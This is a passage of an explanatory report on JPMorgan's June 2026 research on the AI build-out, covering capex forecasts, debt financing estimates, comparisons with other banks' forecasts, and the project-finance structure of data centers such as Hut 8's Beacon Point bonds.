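# JPMorgan's June 2026 analysis of the AI boom: spending, debt, profits and signs of exuberance

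## What JPMorgan published in June 2026

JPMorgan Chase is the largest bank in the United States. It lends to companies, arranges their bond and share sales, manages money for institutions and wealthy families, and publishes research for its clients. In June 2026 several of its teams published work on the AI build-out, which includes the construction of data centers (warehouses of servers that train and run AI models) and the chips and power equipment that go into them. These documents come from different businesses within the bank, were written for different readers, and do not always agree, though journalists often reported them all as the view of "JPMorgan".

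### The vocabulary

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The biggest spenders on AI are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers and rent out computing power. The usual list is Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, though some analysts leave out Oracle.

A hyperscaler can pay for capex out of its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before capital expenditure. Free cash flow is what remains after capex, so it can fall even while operating cash flow rises. According to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), a Fortune article on one of the June documents, JPMorgan expects the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027 and their capex to exceed $1.1 trillion that year. At exactly those figures, their combined free cash flow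 would be minus $200 billion, and they would need to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the shortfall.

Rating agencies give high-grade (or investment-grade) bonds, which they judge unlikely to default, a rating of BBB- or Baa3 or higher. Debt rated below that is called high-yield or junk, and bankers call lending to such borrowers, through bonds or loans, leveraged finance. A borrower's credit spread is the extra yield it pays over government bonds of similar maturity. For example, when the developer Hut 8 sold bonds in June 2026 to build a data center in Texas, it paid 1.65 percentage points more than the US Treasury, according to J.P. Morgan, which led the sale. A narrow spread means that lenders see little risk, or at least that they are asking for little in return for bearing it.

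### Five documents

The $5.5 trillion figure comes from JPMorgan's credit strategists, who study corporate debt. On 16 June a team under Tarek Hamid sent out *AI Capex 2.0: If You Build It, They Will Finance It*, which estimated that the build-out would cost $5.5 trillion through 2030, including $4.1 trillion of debt. The Chinese financial site 金融界 described it in detail in *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026). The estimate was $400 billion higher than the strategists' forecast of the previous November, which Bloomberg covered in *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). They counted more than $300 billion of AI and data center bonds sold in the seven months between the two forecasts. The borrowing did not alarm them, because they considered the hyperscalers extremely profitable and believed they were using debt while it was attractive. If interest rates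 became less attractive, they thought the companies could fall back on operating cash flow or sell shares.

Around 17 June, another JPMorgan strategist, Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, wrote a note comparing trading in chip stocks with the dotcom years of the late 1990s.

Both men work in Global Research, the division that writes for the bank's trading and investing clients. The division released its outlook for the second half of the year on 24 June, according to *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (Estrada, 2026). Structured Retail Products (2026), a trade publication, gives the outlook's title as *Mid-year market outlook 2026: The tug of war continues*. The outlook repeats the $5.5 trillion and $4.1 trillion totals from Hamid's note of eight days earlier, so the matching figures are one estimate published twice.

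It is also the document behind the headline that the AI boom is profitable "for now". Those words appear outside quotation marks in Estrada's headline and summary, so the qualification may be the analysts' or the journalist's.

J.P. Morgan's analysts discussed their views on a podcast, *2026 mid-year outlook* (2026). Mislav Matejka, head of global equity strategy, credited the AI trade with nearly all of the stock market's resilience through a half-year of war in the Middle East and rising bond yields. He expected the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies weighted by market value, to reach fresh highs. He also called the market extremely narrow, with the share of stocks beating global benchmarks over the previous three months at a record low. Stephen Dulake, co-head of global fundamental research, said the most notable thing about credit markets was how little had happened in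 them. He thought spreads could widen a little in the second half of the year but was "not overly sold" on their widening a lot.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which runs investment funds, published a separate midyear outlook in regional editions. It is easy to confuse with Global Research's outlook because the names are similar. David Kelly and Gabriela Santos wrote the American edition, *Crosscurrents and Divergence Amidst an Increasing AI Surge*. According to AdvisorAnalyst's *AI Is the Economy Now. Everything Else Is Noise* (2026), they saw AI capex as both the main driver of company earnings and the main risk to share prices, because a few companies now make up so much of the index that even a hint of slower spending could hurt it.

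The Asian edition makes much the same case. In *Global AI investment opportunities and risk*, a chapter dated 11 June, Rasid and Chiu (2026) argued that the long-run case for AI was intact but that broad stock indices had become bets on uninterrupted AI momentum. The European edition, J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Mid-Year Investment Outlook 2026* (2026), is subtitled "Enough fuel in the engine". Its AI chapter argues, in more detail than the American summary, that the companies selling chips, memory and components to the hyperscalers are being paid now, whatever the hyperscalers eventually earn on their data centers. On average, analysts expected US chip companies' earnings to grow 98% in 2026, more than five times as fast as the hyperscalers'.

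The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market* reported that "J.P. Morgan" had found signs of exuberance in AI stocks and had traced most of the S&P 500's profits to 42 AI companies, but it named neither an author nor a title. The source is clearly Cembalest (2026), in *Semiquincententacles*, a special edition of the long-running series *Eye on the Market*, published on J.P. Morgan's own site. It contains the phrase "signs of investor exuberance" word for word, the same basket of 42 companies, and the same figures for Nvidia's shrinking share of the AI chip market. Michael Cembalest is chairman of market and investment strategy for J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management. He had already used the basket in Cembalest (2026), in *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026*, published on New Year's Day. The cover of the June paper gives only the month, but some of its charts run to 22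 June, so he can't have finished it before then.

Cembalest wrote that the 42 companies had driven 65% to 80% of the index's "returns, profits and capital spending". The Decoder reported this as profits, revenues and investments, but returns are what shareholders gain, while revenues are what companies sell. The paper is about the hold of the United States on world finance, 250 years after independence, and its roughly 40 pages cover topics including the dollar, foreign capital, Taiwan and the rule of law. It is much less of a bubble warning than the headline suggests. The signs of exuberance take up one page, after a page of tables in which American companies out-earn European, Japanese and Chinese ones in most sectors. In discussing AI, Cembalest concedes that some of his thoughts about the future "may be wildly off the mark".

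Readers outside the bank's client list know the first two documents in the table below only through journalists, and the third partly so.

| Document | Authors and business | Date in June 2026 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Capex 2.0: If You Build It, They Will Finance It* | Tarek Hamid and colleagues, Global Research | 16 | Press accounts |
| Note on chip stocks | Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, Global Research | About 17 | Press accounts |
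| *Mid-year market outlook 2026: The tug of war continues* | Global Research | 24 | Press accounts and a public podcast |
| Midyear investment outlook, in regional editions | Kelly and Santos (US), Rasid and Chiu (AI chapter, Asia), J.P. Morgan Asset Management | Mid-June; Asian chapter 11 | Public |
| *Semiquincententacles* | Michael Cembalest, Asset & Wealth Management | 22 or later | Public |

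J.P. Morgan's *Promise and Pressure* (2026) sometimes appears alongside these outlooks, but it was published the month before. J.P. Morgan Private Bank (2026) released it on 11 May, complaining that the prevailing story about AI had become too pessimistic. *Promise and Pressure* comes from the businesses that serve wealthy individuals and is the most bullish of the outlooks, suggesting that the AI "supercycle" may only be starting.

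### What the bank stands to gain

JPMorgan makes money from the boom that its analysts forecast, and it describes some of the deals on a page about financing data centers. It originated $9.6 billion of construction loans for the Abilene, Texas, campus of Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers and energy. As sole underwriter, the bank alone committed to supply the money and would have had to keep any of the debt it could not pass on to other lenders. In April it led a $5.25 billion sale of notes by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. The $4.25 billion Hut 8 bond sale took place in June, the same month as the forecasts.

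Banks charge fees for arranging such deals, so JPMorgan gains when AI companies borrow more and loses business if investors get scared. Hamid's team writes about closely related subjects. In their November report, as Bloomberg quoted it, the strategists said the real question was "how will financings be structured to access every capital market?" That is a sensible question for a credit analyst to ask, but structuring financings is also a service that JPMorgan sells.

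The businesses are formally separate. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, bars investment bankers from supervising research analysts or influencing their pay. Asset management is separate from both and has its own clients. In the small print of *Promise and Pressure*, J.P. Morgan warns that its views "may differ from other JPMorgan Chase & Co. affiliates and employees" and that it should not be treated as a research report.

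The views differ, sometimes on basic figures. For example, JPMorgan has at least two forecasts for hyperscaler capex in 2026. Global Research expects $650 billion, according to Estrada, while J.P. Morgan's page on data center financing gives $697 billion. The $47 billion gap may come from timing or from which companies each team counts.

The contrast is sharper on the mood of investors. John Servidea, who helps run the bank's investment-grade financing business, says on the same J.P. Morgan page that "blind euphoria" would be a warning sign, but that he isn't seeing it. Cembalest, however, was listing signs of exuberance in June, and Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had told an investor conference on 27 May that there was "a lot of exuberance out there", as there had been in 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007 (Fortune, 2026). Both views can be true because they mostly describe different investors.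 Cembalest's evidence comes mainly from traders in chip stocks and options. Servidea is talking about the buyers of data center debt, who he says still research each borrower, though he is the only one of the three whose job is to sell that debt.

The conflict of interest probably shouldn't count much against the spending forecasts. A bank that wanted to promote the boom would tend to publish high numbers, but the 2026 capex figure from Global Research is lower than the one on the bank's own page about financing data centers. Outsiders can also check the figure against the spending that hyperscalers report every quarter. The bank's position is even an advantage here, because a lender on this scale sees loan terms and order books that most outside analysts never do.

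Quarterly filings can't settle JPMorgan's judgments that hyperscalers borrow by choice, that they could stop when they liked, and that bond markets will take trillions more of their debt without demanding much higher spreads. These judgments may well be true, but they are convenient for JPMorgan, which arranges the borrowing, so they need support from someone who doesn't earn money when the bonds sell.

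Asset managers collect fees on money that stays invested, so a warning from that side of the firm deserves a little extra credit. It deserves only a little because, according to AdvisorAnalyst's summary, Kelly and Santos follow their warning with a recommendation to spread money into private equity, real assets and hedge funds, which asset managers sell.

The documents have separate authors but partly rely on one another. Cembalest cites Hamid's note when he compares the cost of running different AI chips, and the midyear outlook appears to have taken its totals from the same note. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with an analyst at another firm would be.

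## From $5.5 trillion of spending to $4.1 trillion of debt

Press accounts of Hamid's June note differ on who would spend the $5.5 trillion. 金融界 reported that it would be the operators of hyperscale data centers, while Estrada described the figure as total global AI-related capital expenditure. Estrada's reading is almost certainly right. The strategists' first estimate, in November 2025, covered "global data center and AI infrastructure and related power supplies", according to an extract in MacroBusiness' *AI to the moon* (2025). They also expected junk-rated borrowers to raise some of the money, whereas most hyperscalers have high credit ratings.

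The total therefore covers data center buildings, the chips and other equipment inside them, and their power supply, in any country and regardless of who pays. For example, it includes any money a developer spends on a data center that it rents to a hyperscaler. The November estimate covered 2026 to 2030. The June estimate also ends in 2030, and the strategists still spoke of five years of funding, so it presumably includes all of 2026.

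InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's text, gave the bank's range as $5 trillion to $7 trillion. In the extract, however, the strategists give "over $5 trillion" as their own view and attribute the $7 trillion to a consultant. JPMorgan did not forecast $7 trillion itself until a year later.

### Counting in gigawatts

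The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, because power limits how many chips they can run. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In November 2025 Hamid's team assumed that builders would add 122 gigawatts worldwide between 2026 and 2030. Dividing that month's estimate of $5.1 trillion by 122 gives about $42 billion per gigawatt.

An academic estimate is almost the same. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimated that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. About two-thirds of that pays for computing equipment and the rest for real estate and power. If JPMorgan's total splits the same way, about $3.7 trillion of the $5.5 trillion would go to computing equipment.

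The number of gigawatts is much harder to forecast than the cost per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh expected the United States alone to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, with another 118 gigawatts to follow. He put the investment at $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year, compared with $1.1 trillion a year for the whole world in JPMorgan's June total. His period runs three years longer, but that can't explain why his annual figure for one country is higher than JPMorgan's for the world. Most of the gap probably comes from how much of the planned construction each forecaster expects to happen. According to InvestmentNews, Hamid's team thought that only physical constraints such as computing resources, land and energy would limit demand, so their capacity figure is largely a guess about how quickly those constraints will ease.

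Estrada attributes the $400 billion increase between November and June to more capacity and a shift in financing. More capacity can account for all of it. At $42 billion per gigawatt, $400 billion buys between nine and ten gigawatts, which would raise the five-year total from 122 to about 132. Higher prices may also have contributed, since J.P. Morgan's page on data center financing lists rising memory prices among the pressures on projects. A shift in financing mostly changes who pays. It can add some interest to construction costs, but it mainly affects the debt figure.

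### Who was to pay

The strategists broke down each total by funding source. In the table, structured products are securities backed by a pool of loans, leases or rents, such as bonds repaid from data center rents. Alternative capital is mostly private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make and do not sell on public markets.

| Source of money | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
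| High-grade bonds | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Leveraged finance | $150 billion | $350 billion |
| Structured products | Up to $200 billion | $300 billion |
| Alternative capital | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Companies' internal cash | About $1.85 trillion, including any new equity | $1 trillion |
| New equity | Included above | $400 billion |
| Total | $5.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion |

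The strategists expected up to $40 billion of structured products a year, which gives the November entry of $200 billion over five years. The November entry of $1.85 trillion is $5.1 trillion minus the four kinds of outside funding listed above it.

Some of the June coverage confused the November and June figures. The day after Hamid's note, DoNews' *摩根大通上调AI资本支出预测* (2026) reported that JPMorgan had raised its forecast but gave $1.5 trillion of high-grade bonds, $150 billion of leveraged finance and 122 gigawatts, all from November. According to a disclaimer under the item, an AI model generated it. The quickest way to tell which forecast a report uses is to check its figure for high-grade bonds, which is $1.5 trillion in November's version and $2.1 trillion in June's.

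The first four June items add up to $4.15 trillion, and all six add up to $5.55 trillion. Both sums are $50 billion above the published totals, probably because of rounding. Subtracting $1 trillion of internal cash and $400 billion of new equity from the published $5.5 trillion leaves $4.1 trillion, the published debt figure. JPMorgan must therefore be counting essentially all of the alternative capital as debt, since the debt would be only $2.75 trillion without it.

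Some of the $1.4 trillion may not be debt. In November the strategists suggested that private credit and governments could supply it, but a government might give grants or take shares instead of lending, and private investment funds also buy stakes in data centers. 金融界 describes the $1.4 trillion as the amount still needed once every other source has contributed, and InvestmentNews called it a funding gap. The strategists seem to have calculated it by subtraction, without estimating what private lenders could supply. About a third of the $4.1 trillion therefore rests on the assumption that someone will lend whatever is missing.

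The same method gives $3.25 trillion of debt for November, or 64% of the total. By June the share was 75%, and debt had risen by about $850 billion while the total had risen by $400 billion. Had the share stayed at 64%, the June debt figure would have been about $3.5 trillion. Roughly $250 billion of the new debt therefore came from the bigger build-out, and $600 billion from companies borrowing instead of using their own money. InvestmentNews reported in November that the largest part of the funding would come from the hyperscalers themselves, but by June the largest part was high-grade bonds.

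According to Estrada, JPMorgan raised its debt estimate because loan-to-cost ratios had risen. Loans were covering more than 85% of costs on average for projects that developers finance this way. The 75% debt share is for total spending, which includes spending by companies that need no project loan. A hyperscaler can pay for construction with its own cash, corporate bonds or any mix of the two.

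A rough calculation reconciles the two percentages. It assumes that the $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds is all general company borrowing and that the other $2 trillion of debt is all project loans. If those loans cover 85% of project costs, they would support about $2.4 trillion of projects. The bonds would then cover about two-thirds of the remaining $3.1 trillion of spending. Across all $5.5 trillion, debt's share is 75%. The actual division is less clear, because some high-grade bonds finance single projects and some junk-rated companies borrow for general purposes.

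### Does the total fit the annual forecasts?

Global Research's yearly forecasts for hyperscaler capex, $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027, make it possible to check the total. If spending simply stayed at $1.1 trillion from 2027 through 2030, the five-year sum would be:

$0.65 trillion + (4 × $1.1 trillion) = $5.05 trillion

That leaves $450 billion, or $90 billion a year, for Chinese technology companies, specialist firms such as CoreWeave, independent developers, governments and much of the power supply. If hyperscaler capex grew by even 6.5% a year after 2027, it would account for the whole $5.5 trillion.

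Builders other than the hyperscalers were already spending far more than $90 billion a year. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reports, in an AI-generated table, that the research firm Dell'Oro expected worldwide data center capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Subtracting JPMorgan's $650 billion for the hyperscalers leaves at least $350 billion for the others. If the others kept spending at that rate for five years, the total for all builders would be about $6.8 trillion.

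The $5.5 trillion total could still be right if it leaves out part of what the hyperscalers spend. Amazon's capex includes warehouses for its retail business, and all of the hyperscalers buy servers for ordinary cloud computing and replace old equipment. An estimate based on new gigawatts could easily miss replacements. But about a quarter of hyperscaler capex would have to fall outside the total for it to include $350 billion a year of spending by everyone else. That is believable for 2026 but less so for 2030, because AI accounts for most of the growth in spending.

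The funding plan has a similar problem. JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion a year by 2027, yet the plan uses only $1 trillion of internal cash over five years, or $200 billion a year. In November the strategists noted that the companies were already putting about $500 billion a year of their own money into capex. Some of the remaining cash could go to shareholders or to projects outside the total. Otherwise, the hyperscalers would be borrowing much more than they needed. The June plan is therefore more useful for showing which markets might supply money than for predicting how much the hyperscalers must borrow.

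So the scope probably differs, and the $5.5 trillion total was probably too low as well. If JPMorgan's forecast of $1.1 trillion for 2027 is right, spending by 2030 will probably exceed that total unless the hyperscalers cut back after 2027.

### What other forecasters expected

UBS's forecast for AI-related capex was higher than JPMorgan's for 2026 and lower for 2027. In the same month as Hamid's note, UBS forecast about $820 billion in 2026 and $990 billion in 2027, according to investingLive (2026), and thought both figures were more likely to be too low than too high. If spending matched those forecasts, it would have to grow by about 11% a year after 2027 to reach $5.5 trillion over the five years. JPMorgan's five-year total therefore looks reasonable given UBS's annual forecasts, but low given JPMorgan's own.

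JPMorgan's $650 billion figure for hyperscaler capex in 2026 was probably out of date when Global Research published it. In April, Dimon's letter to shareholders had put AI spending for the year at $725 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *JPMorgan*, although the letter may have counted different companies. According to the bond manager PIMCO, the average forecast for the five largest hyperscalers rose from roughly $480 billion at the start of the year to nearly $690 billion. By 3 August it had reached $791 billion, according to *AI's next act doesn't have to choose* by Gupta and Roberts (2026), strategists at J.P. Morgan's own private bank. In September, Van Nieuwerburgh put spending by the same five companies above $800 billion. Analysts rely heavily on the spending plans that companies give investors, and the companies kept raising those plans.

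The forecast for 2027 held up much better. PIMCO put the average estimate for that year at $870 billion, well below JPMorgan's $1.1 trillion, but other analysts then raised their estimates toward JPMorgan's. On 5 November the investment bank Jefferies put the average at $1.04 trillion for just four companies, excluding Oracle, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected hyperscaler capex to grow 50% to $1.2 trillion, as 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026) reported, though the London research firm Entext expected only about 25% growth.

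Still larger forecasts usually cover more companies. The research firm TrendForce added four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to the usual American five and forecast more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce's figure for 2026 is $957 billion, compared with an average of $791 billion for the American five, which suggests that the Chinese companies were spending about $165 billion a year. That is nearly twice what JPMorgan's June figures leave for the rest of the world. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2027 covers eight companies, although the headline of Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion on AI* (2026) attributes it to four.

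| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Global Research | June | Hyperscalers | $650 billion | Over $1.1 trillion |
| UBS | June | All AI-related | $820 billion | $990 billion |
| Average cited by Gupta and Roberts | August | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | $791 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| TrendForce | October | The same five and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
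| Average cited by Jefferies | November | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | Not given | $1.04 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | Autumn | Eight companies | Not given | $1.6 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | November | Hyperscalers | About $800 billion, implied by its growth rate | $1.2 trillion |
| JPMorgan credit strategists | November | All AI-related | Over $700 billion, implied by "almost double" | $1.4 trillion |

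### The $7 trillion revision

In late November 2026 Hamid and a colleague, Nathaniel Rosenbaum, replaced the June estimate. They now expected the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, according to 东方财富网. Expected capacity was 24% higher than in the estimate of a year earlier, and the implied cost per gigawatt was 11% higher, up from about $42 billion to $46 billion. More building therefore explains most of the increase in total cost.

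The increase from $5.5 trillion to $7 trillion overstates how much the strategists raised their forecast, because the new five-year period drops 2026 and adds 2031. They expected AI-related capex to almost double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, which implies a little over $700 billion in 2026. If spending then stays at $1.4 trillion a year through 2030, the total for the period covered by the June estimate is roughly $6.3 trillion, about $800 billion more than that estimate. The other $700 billion of the increase comes from the change of period.

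The implied figure for 2026 also suggests that the strategists' worldwide total for AI leaves out some of what the hyperscalers buy. Other forecasters were by then expecting those five American companies alone to have a total capex of around $800 billion. Unless the strategists were using "almost double" very loosely, their worldwide figure was no bigger than that.

This time the annual and five-year figures agree, since five years at $1.4 trillion comes to $7 trillion. The strategists also expected spending to level off, with quarterly growth slowing sharply or stopping by early 2028. Sabah's *Yapay zeka yatırımlarında rekor beklenti! JPMorgan 2028'e dikkat çekti* (2026) reported that cautious comments from Tencent and Alibaba might be early signs of the slowdown. Alibaba had suggested it might lower its goal of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers.

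Other forecasters also expected a slowdown, but they disagreed about its size. Morgan Stanley thought cloud companies' capex growth would slow to 12% in 2028. Vicky Redwood, an economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, expected AI investment to shrink by about 10% that year. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thought the race might peak as early as 2026, or at least pause. If spending changed at Redwood's rate from JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion and then stayed flat for three years, the five-year total would be $6.4 trillion. At Morgan Stanley's rate, it would be $7.7 trillion. The disagreement about 2028 alone therefore changes the total by $1.3 trillion, about three times the revision that made headlines in June.

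The strategists now wanted $2.9 trillion of equity over the five years, most of it from companies' internal cash, compared with $1.4 trillion of cash and new equity in June. Subtracting this from the $7 trillion total leaves $4.1 trillion of debt, the same amount as in June, for a much larger build-out. Debt's share of the total therefore falls from 75% to 59%, which is also lower than in November 2025. 东方财富网 attributed the shift to a debt market close to the limit of what it can absorb. In June the strategists had treated the hyperscalers' cash as a fallback if borrowing became unattractive, but by November they were relying on it.

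For 2027 the strategists expected public debt issuance to include $450 billion of high-grade bonds, up from $368 billion in 2026, along with $65 billion of leveraged finance and $25 billion to $35 billion of structured products. That comes to about $545 billion, some of it for projects that builders won't start paying for until 2028. Five years at that rate would supply $2.7 trillion of the $4.1 trillion. Private lenders or others would again have to provide the remaining $1.4 trillion.

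## How a data center is built mostly with borrowed money

### Who owes the money

When Meta sells an ordinary bond, it takes on corporate debt, which Meta itself owes and can repay from all its income, including advertising. This debt is usually unsecured, so bondholders have no claim on any particular building. If Meta defaulted, they and its other unsecured creditors would share what was left after any secured lenders had taken their collateral. A single failed data center wouldn't cost bondholders anything as long as the rest of the business could pay them. J.P. Morgan describes corporate debt as fast and flexible, since the company can spend the money on buildings, power or chips.

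Project debt is backed by a single data center. The developer sets up a subsidiary that owns the site and does nothing else, and the subsidiary borrows the money. It pledges the building, the lease and its bank accounts to the lenders, and the developer usually pledges its shares in the subsidiary too. After a default, the lenders can take over the data center and collect the rent. If the debt is non-recourse, they can't make the developer cover a shortfall.

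JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion includes both kinds of debt, and both can earn a high-grade rating. But repayment of a Meta bond depends on a company with many customers, while a project bond may depend on one tenant moving in and paying rent for 15 years.

### From a power connection to a bond

Developers generally start with electricity, because a grid connection can take years to arrange. Hut 8, a Bitcoin miner turned data center developer, finds power, secures the land and the grid connection, signs a tenant, borrows, and then builds, its chief executive, Asher Genoot, told investors (Hut 8, 2026). Without a tenant, a developer has no rent to borrow against, so it pays for the early work mostly with its own money. At that stage it may not know what it will build. Hut 8 first planned to mine Bitcoin at Beacon Point, its site in Nueces County, Texas, because it wasn't sure the location would suit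 AI.

The lease makes large-scale borrowing possible. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that works on these deals, argues that a project bond's rating is "in substance, a rating of the lease". The tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent set the highest rating the bond can get, but bad lease terms can make the rating much lower.

Lenders prefer a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, because it makes the owner's income almost as predictable as the interest on a bond. That income is less certain if the tenant can leave early or withhold rent when the power fails. Rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that a tenant is free to refuse, so the debt should be small enough to repay, or nearly repay, within the first term. Clifford Chance also advises developers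 to stop the tenant from transferring the lease to a financially weaker company, and to have the tenant agree in advance to keep paying rent to whoever owns the building after a foreclosure. Developers need to secure these terms before they sign, because afterwards the tenant has little reason to agree to them.

Once the lease is signed, the developer can take out a construction loan from banks or private credit funds. According to S&P Global (2026), the median bank loan for data centers in 2025 was $40 million, but a few very large loans raised the average to $1.2 billion. Banks usually share the largest loans. In December 2025, JPMorgan and ten other lenders split a $6.92 billion loan to the developer QTS.

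Once the building is open and the tenant is paying, the developer typically sells longer-term debt and uses the proceeds to repay the construction lenders, who can then lend to another project. Bankers call this the take-out. The new debt may be a bond backed by one data center or a structured product backed by many. KBRA (2026), a rating agency, rated notes that the operator TierPoint had secured on 34 data centers with about $491 million of recurring revenue a year. Losing one tenant would hurt those noteholders much less than it would hurt the holders of a bond on a single building.

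The longer-term debt may itself need refinancing. KBRA rated $3.25 billion of QTS loans A+, but it warned that a large balance would remain when the loans fell due and that full repayment relied on tenants renewing their leases. QTS will then have to find new lenders, at whatever interest rate they demand.

### The Beacon Point bonds

Hut 8 sold bonds to finance Beacon Point instead of taking out a construction loan, so bond investors took on the risk of an unfinished building, which banks or private funds normally carry. Hut 8 (2026) announced most of the terms on 4 June, and the sale closed five days later.

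| Term | Beacon Point |
|---|---|
| Amount | $4.25 billion |
| Borrower | Beacon Point DC LLC, a subsidiary of Hut 8 |
| Interest rate | 6.129%, or 1.65 percentage points above US Treasuries |
| Repayment | Every six months from May 2030 to November 2042 |
| Rating | Baa2 from Moody's, equivalent to BBB |
| What it pays for | A data center with 352 megawatts of computing capacity, and its substation |
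| Tenant | An unnamed company rated AA- or higher |
| Lease | 15 years, triple-net, $9.8 billion in total |
| Security | First claim on nearly all the borrower's assets, and on the shares in it |
| Recourse to Hut 8 | None |

Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported in May that Hut 8 declined to name the tenant. The rating requirement rules out Oracle and every specialist AI cloud company, so the tenant must be among the world's strongest corporate borrowers.

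In July the same company leased a second building on the site on nearly the same terms. Hut 8 (2026) expected each lease to bring in an average of $655 million a year after the landlord's costs. Since the rent rises by 3% a year, that income would grow from about $527 million in the first year to about $797 million in the last.

The lease income appears to be enough to repay the bonds with some room to spare. Interest on $4.25 billion comes to about $260 million a year. If the borrower paid interest and principal in equal installments from 2030, the payments would total about $480 million a year, and the average income from the lease would cover them nearly 1.4 times. Lenders call this multiple the debt service coverage ratio. KBRA gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a campus in Michigan with a much lower average ratio of 1.14. At that ratio, losing about 12% of its income would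 leave the borrower unable to make its payments in full.

The scheduled payments repay all the debt by 2042, so the project never has to refinance. Hut 8 (2026) also set aside part of the proceeds as a reserve for debt payments. The contract for River Bend, its sister project in Louisiana, illustrates the other protections lenders obtain. According to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the River Bend borrower faces limits on new debt, dividends, asset sales and changes to the lease. If a default ends the lease, the borrower must offer to buy back the notes at face value.

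The promise to buy back the notes is weaker than it sounds, because the borrower's only business is the data center. Without a tenant, it would have no rent and could buy back the notes only with a large termination payment or new borrowing supported by another tenant's rent. Clifford Chance therefore wants any right to terminate a lease to come with a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt.

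The bigger risk is probably construction. The Beacon Point notes are rated at least five steps below the tenant's debt, and Clifford Chance attributes gaps of this kind to structural risks, such as a project not being finished. The tenant owes rent but doesn't guarantee the notes. Tenants normally start paying only when the building is ready, though the Michigan leases fix a starting date in advance. Hut 8's head of investor relations conceded on the earnings call that the company had not yet delivered projects of this size on this timetable for customers of this quality.

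Hut 8 has reduced the risk partly by contracting the engineering group Jacobs to build the first phase. The financing relies on a guaranteed maximum price, which should protect investors from most cost overruns. Hut 8 also has an agreement with the local utility for all the power the campus needs, and in July it still expected the first electricity in early 2027. The price guarantee doesn't prevent delays, however, and interest on the notes starts in November 2026 whether or not any rent is coming in.

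Investors seem to have taken the tenant into account. They accepted a spread 0.2 percentage points narrower at Beacon Point than at River Bend six weeks earlier, which saves Hut 8 about $8.5 million a year on a deal of this size. River Bend's tenant is Fluidstack, a young cloud company without a credit rating whose rent Google backs, while Beacon Point's tenant is itself highly rated. Clifford Chance thinks the narrower spread is consistent with investors rewarding the stronger lease, but cautions that the timing and the construction arrangements also differed.

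### What a high loan-to-cost ratio means

The loan-to-cost ratio is the share of a project's cost paid for with debt. The developer's own money, or equity, covers the rest and takes the first losses. The table shows how much a $1 billion project can fall in value before the equity is gone, assuming it was initially worth its cost and the developer has not repaid any of the loan.

| Loan-to-cost ratio | Loan | Equity | Fall in value that wipes out the equity |
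|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $850 million | $150 million | 15% |
| 90% | $900 million | $100 million | 10% |
| 95% | $950 million | $50 million | 5% |

Any further fall in the data center's value reduces the lenders' collateral. The owner may keep paying them as long as the rent comes in, but a lender that had to sell the data center would not get all its money back.

Several large deals are in line with JPMorgan's average debt share of more than 85%, and Estrada reported that some ratios exceed 90%. Brown reported in *Bankers Doing Data Center Financings Had No Respite This Summer* that Meta arranged in August 2025 to borrow $26 billion for data centers alongside $3 billion of equity, making debt 90% of the total. The same month, Stocktwits' *JPMorgan, Japan's MUFG Near $22 Billion Financing Deal For Data Center* described a $22 billion loan for a $25 billion Texas campus, or 88% of the cost.

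J.P. Morgan says that Beacon Point borrowed 95% of its cost, the highest share ever for a bond on this kind of data center. Milbank (2026), a law firm for Hut 8, instead credits River Bend with the 95%. The two projects may have tied, or one of the firms may have mixed them up. If 95% is right for Beacon Point, the project cost about $4.47 billion, and Hut 8 needed about $224 million of equity. A 5% cost overrun would then require about another $224 million, unless the builder had to absorb it.

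JPMorgan attributed the high ratios to favorable credit conditions and "perceived value creation". The first reason doesn't explain much, since lenders' willingness to cover 90% of a project's cost is a large part of what people mean by favorable credit conditions. The second is more substantial. In JPMorgan's example, a developer spends $15 million per megawatt and its market capitalization, the total value of its shares, rises by $25 million.

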